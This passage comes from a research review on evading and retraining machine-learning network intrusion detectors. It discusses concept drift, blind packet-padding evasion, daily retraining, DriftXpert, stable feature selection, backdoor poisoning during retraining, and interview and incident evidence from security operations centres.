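and either can change. P(x) changes when a company adopts video calls and long, heavy flows become common. P(y | x) changes when the same flow record comes to mean something else, for example when intruders start using a remote-access tool that only the IT department used before. A change in P(y | x) is harder to notice because the traffic can look the same as ever.

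Drift in intrusion detection has three main causes, as Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*. Ordinary traffic changes as people adopt new services, new attack tools appear, and attackers change tactics because security teams are tracking them. For example, an intruder may guess passwords more slowly after the system starts blocking fast guessing. Past traffic is a poor guide to this third kind of change because the intruder chooses what to change and when.

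A test on a random split of the data misses the effects of new services, new attacks and attackers' reactions to the detector. Suppose a dataset covers twelve months and researchers randomly assign 80% of its records to training. The model then trains on about 80% of December's flows before they test it on the rest of December, so it has already seen that month's new services and attacks. The data contains no reactions to the detector because the recording ended before the detector existed. Training on early months and testing on later ones shows the effect of new services and attacks, but to study reactions, someone has to attack the finished detector.

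### Blind changes against an ageing detector

An attacker may try to evade a detector without knowing that drift has already weakened it. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) studied this case in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*. They used public packet recordings of benign and malicious traffic, spanning several years, from a real organisation with more than 300 hosts. They added small random amounts of padding to malicious packets, which keeps the attack working and requires no knowledge of the model. They then compared the altered attacks with the originals in two case studies, one covering 8 days and the other 4 years, with 48 detectors in all.

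The changes lowered detection rates under drift, so the effects of drift and evasion can add up. In some cases, however, the changes worked against the attacker. In their review of the study, elShehaby and Matrawy add that the effect varied considerably between model types and that some changes had no statistically significant effect.

One possible reason for the reversal is that a blind change can make the detector catch attack flows it would have missed because of drift. Suppose a change makes the detector miss 20% of the attack flows it would have caught, and catch 20% of those it would have missed. The table shows what would happen to 100 attack flows.

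| Detector | Original flows caught | Altered flows caught |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 95 | 77 |
| Moderate drift | 60 | 56 |
| Severe drift | 30 | 38 |

The same change helps the attacker against an up-to-date detector but hurts against a badly outdated one, which was already letting most flows through. Padding also makes packets larger, so a model that associates larger packets with attacks will be more likely to flag padded traffic, with or without drift.

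The example also shows how drift can distort a robustness score. A defender who measured only the harm done by the alterations would rank the severely drifted detector as the most robust, even though it misses 62 of the 100 altered flows.

Apruzzese and colleagues compare altered attacks with unaltered ones. They don't compare detectors with and without defences, so their results are indirect evidence about defences. But the traffic is real, and an intruder could make the same changes.

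### Which evasion attacks are feasible

In a March 2026 version of *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy support their argument with an attack tree, which starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the conditions needed to reach it. One branch covers direct changes to the model's input, which they consider highly impractical. The other covers changes to packets, which are subject to the requirements and side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues described. The attacker also has to know or guess which fields the model uses.

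Three routes through the tree seemed feasible to them, each with a serious drawback:

- Blind changes need no knowledge of the detector, but they may backfire.
- Probing through indirect signs, as in the attack by Ennaji and colleagues described earlier, relies on signals that also vary with network load and hardware.
- Training a surrogate requires data like the target's. A botnet attack by Debicha and colleagues assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data, far more labelled traffic than an intruder could collect by listening on infected machines.

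They conclude that research on impractical attacks leads to expensive defences that real systems may not need. This is plausible for defences against gradient-based methods but less persuasive for evasion in general. They acknowledge that blind changes are easy to make, and Verkerken and colleagues found in their password-guessing experiments that changing one option could be enough to evade detection.

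### Daily retraining as a defence

elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining makes evasion harder. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, whose records come in daily batches, to train a small fully connected neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine. On each of three consecutive days, they merged the new records with those from earlier days and retrained the models on a random sample. The training data contained no adversarial examples.

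elShehaby and Matrawy simulated an attacker with full knowledge of each model on the first day. They used that day's gradients to attack the model and then its retrained versions on the next two days. They tried FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. The table gives the results for PGD, with false alarm rates calculated from the paper's accuracy, precision and recall.

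| Model | Attacks detected, day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | False alarm rate, day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Convolutional network | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 75% | 11% | 4% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Before the attack, all three models detected nearly every malicious record, with false alarm rates of about 0.5%. Retraining restored most of the lost performance within a day, and elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that it also forces attackers to keep obtaining new gradients.

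However, the attacker in this experiment never updated the attack. Someone who could read the model's gradients on day 1 might also be able to read them on day 3. The results show that an attacker's knowledge can go out of date quickly, but not that the retrained models were harder to evade. Without adversarial training, there is little reason to expect a new attack on the day 3 model to do worse than the original attack on day 1.

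It is also unclear whether the newer data mattered. Retraining on a different random sample of the same day's records would also have changed the model, and the old gradients might have failed just as badly. If so, a defender could get the same benefit by switching between several models trained on the same data.

The support vector machine's recovery is suspiciously complete, since its scores on both later days matched the pre-attack scores to three decimal places for all three attack methods. A linear model retrained partly on the same data would normally keep similar weights, so the changes that fooled it completely on day 1 should still have had some effect on day 2.

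Much of the convolutional network's apparent recovery has little to do with evasion. elShehaby and Matrawy altered the whole test set, including benign records. On day 1 the network still caught 92% of attacks, and its accuracy fell to 58% mainly because it raised alerts on three-quarters of the altered benign records. An intruder trying to stay unnoticed has no reason to cause those false alerts.

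elShehaby and Matrawy argue that against a constantly changing model, carefully computed changes become comparable to random noise. They did not test random noise for comparison. The day-old gradients still got about 10% of altered attacks past the fully connected network, which had missed almost none of the originals. They also expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes, which do not use gradients.

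The dataset immediately supplied correct labels for every new record. On a working network, someone has to find the attacks in yesterday's traffic, including any that evaded the detector, before the model can learn from them.

### Learning new traffic without forgetting old attacks

Daily retraining on all past data takes storage and labelling effort. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes DriftXpert, a system that retrains only when traffic has changed and keeps no old records.

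DriftXpert uses the detector's encoder, the part that turns each flow into a shorter list of numbers before the final verdict. It groups these lists into clusters and sets a limit on how far a flow should lie from its cluster's centre:

limit = average distance + α × standard deviation

The average and standard deviation come from older traffic, and α is a setting. The system then compares the share of recent flows beyond the limit with the share of older flows beyond it, which requires no labels. In the most affected cluster on one company's network, 1,926 of 10,326 recent flows were beyond the limit, compared with 39 of 4,265 older ones, so the recent share was 20.4 times the older share.

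If the ratio is high enough, DriftXpert retrains on recent labelled flows. To preserve what the model has learned, it freezes the encoder's first layer, averages the old and new weights, and penalises large differences between the old and new encoders' representations of flows.

Zha and colleagues tested the system on several months of traffic they collected from a large company in early 2026. They treated the earlier traffic as old data and the later traffic as recent. The later traffic included benign traffic that had changed and attack patterns that had not appeared before.

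| Training | Old attacks detected | False alarm rate, old traffic | Recent attacks detected | False alarm rate, recent traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old traffic only | 95.0% | 3.3% | 89.1% | 1.6% |
| Recent traffic only | 83.9% | 29.1% | 96.4% | 0.8% |
| DriftXpert | 96.1% | 19.9% | 98.1% | 0.8% |

Without any update, the model's detection rate was about 6 percentage points lower on recent attacks than on old ones, a mild loss compared with most of the cross-dataset results. Updating the model with DriftXpert more than recovered this loss, but raised the false alarm rate on old traffic from 3.3% to 19.9%. That would be a problem if old patterns returned, as they do in seasonal traffic. Zha and colleagues emphasise the 96.1% detection rate on old attacks, but a model that raises more alerts usually catches more attacks.

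Tests by Zha and colleagues on public data show how severe forgetting can be. On one split of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a model updated by ordinary further training detected 99.9% of recent attacks but only about 0.01% of old ones. DriftXpert detected 85.3% of the old attacks. Because the researchers split the public datasets by the distribution of the records and not by date, these tests measure forgetting better than they measure ageing.

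The study's threat model excludes drift that adversaries cause, although it lists evasion that imitates benign changes among the threats it covers. The company test used recorded traffic, so it does not show how DriftXpert would perform against an intruder who adapts to it. An altered attack would have to get past the classifier without being flagged as drift, which could make evasion harder. But the drift test relies on the same encoder as the classifier, so one change might evade both. An intruder might also shift traffic slowly enough to keep the ratio low.

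A single evaluation can test both adaptation and evasion. The 2022 paper *ENIDrift* describes a detector that adds sub-classifiers as traffic arrives, and its tests included an adversarial attack.

### Choosing fields that stay stable

Michel and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, try to reduce the need for retraining by choosing fields that change little over time. They give each field a stability score between 0 and 1:

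t-robustness = min[ ½(1 − s) + ½(1 − d), 1 − e ]

Here s is the average change in the field's spread from one period to the next, d is the average change in its distribution, and e is the distribution's average distance from where it started, all scaled from 0 to 1. The score is the smaller of the two terms, which penalises slow drift. If a field changes by 0.02 per period but averages 0.40 from its starting distribution, the first term is 0.98 and the second is 0.60, so the score is 0.60.

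A field that never changes would score 1 but be useless, so Michel and colleagues also require each field to help identify attacks. Their candidates include measures of which machines and ports connect to one another. A port scan, for instance, has to reach many ports, which leaves a star-shaped pattern of connections regardless of packet size or timing.

They tested the selected fields on UGR16, a public dataset of traffic from an internet provider. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which suits data in which attacks are rare, and divided each model's later score by its initial score. In their first scenario, models with the selected fields retained 60% of their initial score in the last test period, compared with 52% for models that used measures of groups in the connection graph and 38% for models with the basic flow fields.

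Even the best set of fields therefore lost about 40% of its initial performance. The ratio also doesn't measure absolute performance, since a model that falls from 0.50 to 0.30 retains the same share as one that falls from 0.90 to 0.54. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss a change in how a field relates to attacks if the field's distribution stays the same. In the notation above, the score tracks P(x) for each field but not P(y | x).

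They argue that an attacker can't remove these connection patterns without giving up the attack's objective. That may be true over the whole attack, but they compute the group measures over windows of 5 and 20 minutes. A patient intruder could spread a scan over days. The attacks in UGR16 are fixed recordings, so they could not change in response to the choice of fields.

### How retraining can go wrong

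Labels arrive late because people have to investigate traffic before they can label it. If that takes two weeks, a model retrained today can't learn reliably from the last two weeks of traffic. DriftXpert reduces this work by having analysts label only the flows it flags as drifted. In the company's second month of traffic, it flagged 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows, or about 3%. But in a test where only part of the traffic had changed, its recall, averaged over changed and unchanged flows, was 84%, so some changed flows would probably not reach an analyst.

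A detector retrained on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose an intruder sends 100 altered attack flows and the detector misses 40. If analysts check only the alerts, 60 flows enter the next training set as malicious and the other 40 as benign. Retraining on these labels teaches the model to classify the successful evasions as benign. The detector may miss more of them, yet its measured accuracy could rise because the test labels contain the same errors.

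Forgetting may also weaken the protection a model gained from adversarial training. Including adversarial examples in every update should reduce this risk. elShehaby and Matrawy's method adds newly detected adversarial examples to ongoing training, but it cannot learn from those the system misses.

An attacker can also plant training data. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) studied an attack in which benign traffic carries a hidden pattern. Because the traffic is benign, its labels are correct, and checking them does not reveal the attack. After retraining, the model associates the pattern with benign traffic, and the attacker adds the same pattern to malicious traffic to evade detection.

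Yudin and colleagues propose to tell adversarial samples from ordinary drift by altering each input slightly and measuring how much the model's output changes. This gave strong signals in preliminary tests on network intrusion and Android malware detection. Methods designed to detect only one of the two were not enough to detect the other. A system that treats all unusual traffic as drift could therefore add an attacker's samples to its training data.

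### When retraining helps and when it erodes a defence

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines Android malware detectors across more than a decade of apps. The detectors became easier to evade as the gap between training and test apps grew, and retraining reduced this loss of robustness but did not remove it. Network traffic may age at a different rate, but unlike the two September studies of intrusion detection, this study measures how robustness to evasion changes over time.

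Retraining helps most against an attacker who cannot easily update what they know about the model, such as one who obtained a copy once or spent weeks probing it. It helps much less against an attacker who has continuing access to the model or never relied on its details. Retraining can also help against new attacks if analysts find them without relying on the detector's alerts, for example by investigating an infected machine.

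Retraining is likely to erode a defence when the model learns from its own verdicts as labels, or when the training data leaves out old attacks and adversarial examples. A defender can check for this erosion after each update by testing the new model on a fixed set of old attacks with reliable labels, then generating new evasions against it. If the new model is more accurate on recent traffic but fails either test, the update has made the system easier to evade.

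## Evidence from organisations and reported incidents

None of the studies described so far measured a defence against evasion in a working intrusion detection system, with real intruders sending the attacks and analysts handling the alerts. Zha and colleagues used traffic from a large company, but it was recorded, and their system was built to cope with drift. Verkerken and colleagues ran attacks on a real home network, but against detectors they had trained themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) comes closer because it concerns a detector in actual use, but that detector looks for malware, not network intrusions. Companies may have measured such defences on their own networks and kept the results private.

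The remaining evidence comes from interviews, surveys and incident records. It can show whether organisations use these defences and what attackers seem to do, but not how well a defence works.

### What organisations say about attacks on their models

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity, for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security, though sometimes one person held both roles. They asked how the organisation protected its models and which of eleven kinds of attack would hurt it most.

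Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, apparently by mistake. Five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of the subject, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Ten organisations named poisoning, the corruption of training data, as the most harmful attack, and two named adversarial examples. These counts are slightly off, because the total across all attacks is 29 although each organisation could choose only one.

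One security analyst worried mainly about malware and targeted phishing emails, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Others assumed that well-known machine-learning toolkits were already secure against such attacks. If buyers leave the problem to their suppliers and the suppliers have not solved it, a published defence may never reach the networks that need it.

The sample included banks, hospitals and a publisher, and the questions covered machine learning in general. A publisher that uses a model to recommend articles has little reason to fear evasion, so the two votes for adversarial examples are weak evidence about intrusion detection. The study also left out start-ups, and most of the organisations were headquartered in the United States or Europe.

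Most of the organisations interviewed had no protection for their models and knew little about the field, so they were poorly placed to judge academic defences. Ennaji and colleagues therefore read too much into the interviews in their December 2025 paper on Adaptive Feature Poisoning, which calls the study new and cites it as evidence of broad agreement that academic defences have limitations.

In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed people much closer to intrusion detection. Between November 2021 and September 2022, they asked 18 practitioners who used, managed or designed security tools what they thought of machine-learning tools compared with rule-based ones.

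Few of the practitioners considered robustness to attack a key factor in choosing a tool. Most cared more about whether it classified activity correctly, and they saw false alarms as the main drawback of learned tools. They generally wanted to run learned tools alongside rules, not instead of them. They also thought rules were easier to evade than learned models. That may be true of a rule that looks for one fixed pattern, but the password-guessing experiments by Verkerken and colleagues showed that changing one character could be enough to evade a learned detector too.

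Mink and colleagues recruited no one from the European Economic Area or mainland China because of privacy laws, and they do not claim their findings apply to practitioners in general. Still, if buyers seldom ask about robustness, vendors have little commercial reason to add defences that raise costs or cause more false alarms.

### The people who check the alerts

In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' card details. A detection tool that Target had bought months earlier raised an alarm, which would have counted as a successful detection in an experiment. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action.

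Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) use the case in *99% False Positives* to introduce their study of security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them in the United Kingdom. The table gives some of the survey answers.

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| My monitoring tools frequently raise false alarms | 14 | 4 | 2 |
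| My monitoring tools frequently miss security events | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Current intrusion detection systems are inadequate | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Most intrusion detection systems raise an overwhelming number of alerts | 12 | 4 | 4 |

The practitioners were much more certain about false alarms than about missed attacks. One likely reason is that a false alarm is visible and takes up someone's time, while a missed attack may leave nothing to notice.

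The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. In the survey, one participant found one real threat in every 100 alerts, which matches the title, but another found 50 in every 200. The interviews suggest that most of the supposed false alarms were what one practitioner called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects something the organisation has decided to accept. For example, a tool may flag every machine with an outdated version of Java, although the company needs that version for an old program.

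This distinction affects how a laboratory false alarm rate translates to a working network. A flow record doesn't indicate whether a company has accepted a risk, so a model can't learn this from it. Analysts get that information from colleagues and asset lists, and sometimes they don't get it. In one centre, analysts investigated a surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

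Only two of the 20 survey participants used machine-learning tools, so the survey complaints mostly concern older kinds of detection. That share is probably higher now, since Verkerken and colleagues describe machine-learning models as increasingly common in operations centres. But a defence that raises more alerts would add to the same workload. Because attacks are rare, even a small rise in the false alarm rate can produce thousands of extra alerts a day.

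Researchers disagree about how serious a problem false alarms are. Alahmadi and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kokulu and colleagues, which found that analysts did not see them as a major issue. Different meanings of "false alarm" may explain part of the disagreement.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested analysts' decisions directly in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They gave 12 full-time analysts at one European security operations centre six cases drawn from alarms in their own workplace. The cases covered more than 30,000 logged events and included a routine vulnerability scan, a misclassified web redirect and an infected file. The analysts had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words.

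The analysts made the right decision in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. More experienced or more confident analysts did not give more accurate explanations. Some analysts said information was missing, although they had all the necessary tools.

These percentages come from only 12 people and six cases, so they could be quite different elsewhere. If a model were retrained on these analysts' labels, about one in six of those labels would be wrong. The weak explanations also matter for incident records, because an analyst who can't explain an ordinary alarm is unlikely to recognise that someone altered an attack to fool a particular model.

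Practitioners also have reasons to distrust published results. Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023), in *SoK*, a review of learned network intrusion detection, report that practitioners remain sceptical of scientific advances, and attribute this to papers that concentrate on outperforming earlier methods and neglect practical matters such as the hardware a detector needs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that random splits inflated results in tests on public datasets, and that overall scores often hid severe failures on particular attacks. A security manager deciding whether to install a defence would learn more from the number of extra alerts per day, the hardware cost and the detection rate for each kind of attack.

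### The argument that real attackers use cheap methods

Practitioners may be right to give evasion of models a low priority. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that a deployed model is only one part of a system, and that an attacker has to get past the whole system. They also argue that attackers weigh effort and expense against benefits, so they will use simple tricks as long as those still work. Defenders make a similar calculation and will deal with common attacks before rare ones.

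Facebook's system for stopping spam has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that differs from an ordinary user's. Only the last layer examines content, and this is where the models that researchers usually attack are mostly used. An attacker who sends thousands of automated queries to study a content model would probably be stopped by the first layer. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

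The second piece of evidence comes from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages imitating 40 commonly targeted websites. Two researchers went through about half of them until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were simple and had been around for decades, and some pages used several. Twenty-five pages altered the style of the imitated company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 cropped parts of the image.

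This sample could not reveal every kind of evasion because it contained only pages that made the detector uncertain. It excluded pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless, which an attacker with detailed knowledge of the model might have produced. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure how attackers made the pages they did find, since a lucky guess and a computed change can look the same.

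In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing pages to evade seven machine-learning detectors. Four teams evaded every detector with every page.

| Final rank | Queries to the detectors | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Method not published |
| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Automated, probably with little human work |

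Researchers often use the number of queries to measure how much effort an attack takes, but the team with the fewest queries took the longest, at 42 days. The team spent some of that time waiting to see how rivals performed, so the figure overstates the work involved. Even so, an attack with few queries may need weeks of expert attention, and so take more human effort than an automated attack with many.

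Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. When they presented the paper in February 2023, they said they had found no real incident in the database involving adversarial examples. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

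### How far the argument applies to networks

All of this evidence about attackers comes from outside network intrusion detection. The paper's review of research adds little, because most of the 88 studies it covers tested images and only 5% tested malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that the paper's main focus was not on networks. Their 2026 study of small detectors relies on it more heavily. There, elShehaby and Matrawy cite it for the absence of any concrete evidence that an intruder has used gradients to evade detection.

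Parts of the argument do fit networks well. Intrusion detection systems often check traffic against known signatures first, and traffic that matches one may never reach the learned model. An intruder also has to avoid other controls, such as monitoring software on the machines themselves. Suppose a learned detector misses 40 of 100 altered attacks, and two other controls each catch half of whatever reaches them. If their mistakes are independent, only ten attacks get through the system. A defence that halves the detector's misses would then stop only five more attacks overall, even though the detector itself would catch 20 more.

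As with ensembles, the calculation fails if the controls share a weakness. For example, an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may look normal to all three.

The argument is less reassuring about evasion in general. If attackers guess, detectors must withstand guesses, and those that Verkerken and colleagues tested often did not. Defences trained on tiny computed changes may therefore fail in practice partly because intruders seldom make such changes.

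Gradient-based tests can be useful even if no intruder ever computes a gradient, because they can find in minutes a weakness that a patient attacker might reach by trial and error. The 2025 study of a production malware detector considers an attacker who follows the same search strategy as a gradient-based attacker but picks candidate changes at random. On a network, an intruder could reach the weakness only if real traffic can produce the required change.

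### Researchers' exercises and criminal attacks

Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on one that the non-profit MITRE keeps for conventional attacks. MITRE now runs such a catalogue, called ATLAS. It includes a 2020 case in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks evaded a machine-learning detector of malware control traffic, the messages between infected machines and the people who control them.

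The case was an exercise in which researchers built a model similar to the company's own detector and adjusted their samples until that model classified them as benign. The exercise is useful evidence that this kind of detector can be fooled, but it doesn't show that criminals have done the same or that the altered traffic would have passed the company's other controls.

Reports that criminals use AI to rewrite their tools show evasion of a learned network detector only if investigators establish that such a detector examined the traffic, would have caught the original tool, and missed the rewritten one. A rewritten program can get past software that scans files and still send the same network traffic as before. In the password-guessing tests, for example, one of the changed options had no effect on the flow records.

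AI could nevertheless change the costs on which the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues depends. They quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce varied attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than computing an adversarial example. AI systems that write software cheaply could reduce that cost. Intruders might then produce many different versions of an attack without computing any gradients, and a defence trained on small changes to old attacks would be poorly prepared for them.

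NIST's 2025 taxonomy treats adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the most resilient defences, but warns that the first two can reduce accuracy and that formal methods need a lot of computation. The taxonomy gives general advice about machine-learning models, based on published research, and does not measure how the defences perform on working networks.

### Why so few incidents become public

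A successful evasion becomes public only if someone notices the intrusion, works out that the attacker fooled a model, and publishes the finding. The chance of a public report is therefore

P(report) = P(noticed) × P(cause identified, if noticed) × P(published, if identified)

Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Each evasion then has a 0.4% chance of becoming public. If there were 100 independent evasions, the chance that none became public would be 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%, so an incident database would most likely contain no record of them.

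The first probability is low because a successful evasion raises no alert. Analysts may find the intrusion later through stolen data or an infected machine, but by then the system may have deleted the relevant traffic. The second is low because many things can cause a missed attack, including drift, a faulty sensor or a kind of attack the model never learned. Siva Kumar and colleagues list forensic methods for compromised models among the tools organisations lacked.

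Companies have reasons to keep evasions secret, since explaining how an intruder avoided a detector may help the next intruder and alarm customers. Secrecy also affects which studies researchers can do. Alahmadi and colleagues reached their participants through senior managers, and some organisations asked to see the survey questions before passing them on. Managers who expect an embarrassing result can decline. The Facebook case describes the design of the spam defences but gives no figures for how often spammers get past each layer.

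Commercial interests can bias this evidence in either direction, because companies that sell detectors have a reason to play down evasion and companies that sell protection for models have a reason to emphasise it. Everyone who wrote the 2020 interview study worked at Microsoft, which sells both AI services and security products. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has authors from Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, which sold protection for AI models. Its conclusion that practitioners reasonably put other threats first is somewhat more credible because it does not obviously serve Robust Intelligence's interests.

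An authorised exercise on a working network would avoid several of these problems. The testers would know every attack they sent, so they could count the ones that nobody noticed. They could run each attack in its original form and in several altered forms, with and without the defence, and record which control caught it and whether an analyst acted on the alert. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that such exercises help assess how likely an attack is to occur, but were largely unexplored for machine learning. The organisation would need to publish only how many attacks of each kind got through and how many false alarms its analysts had to check, so it could keep its network design and the details of the attacks private.
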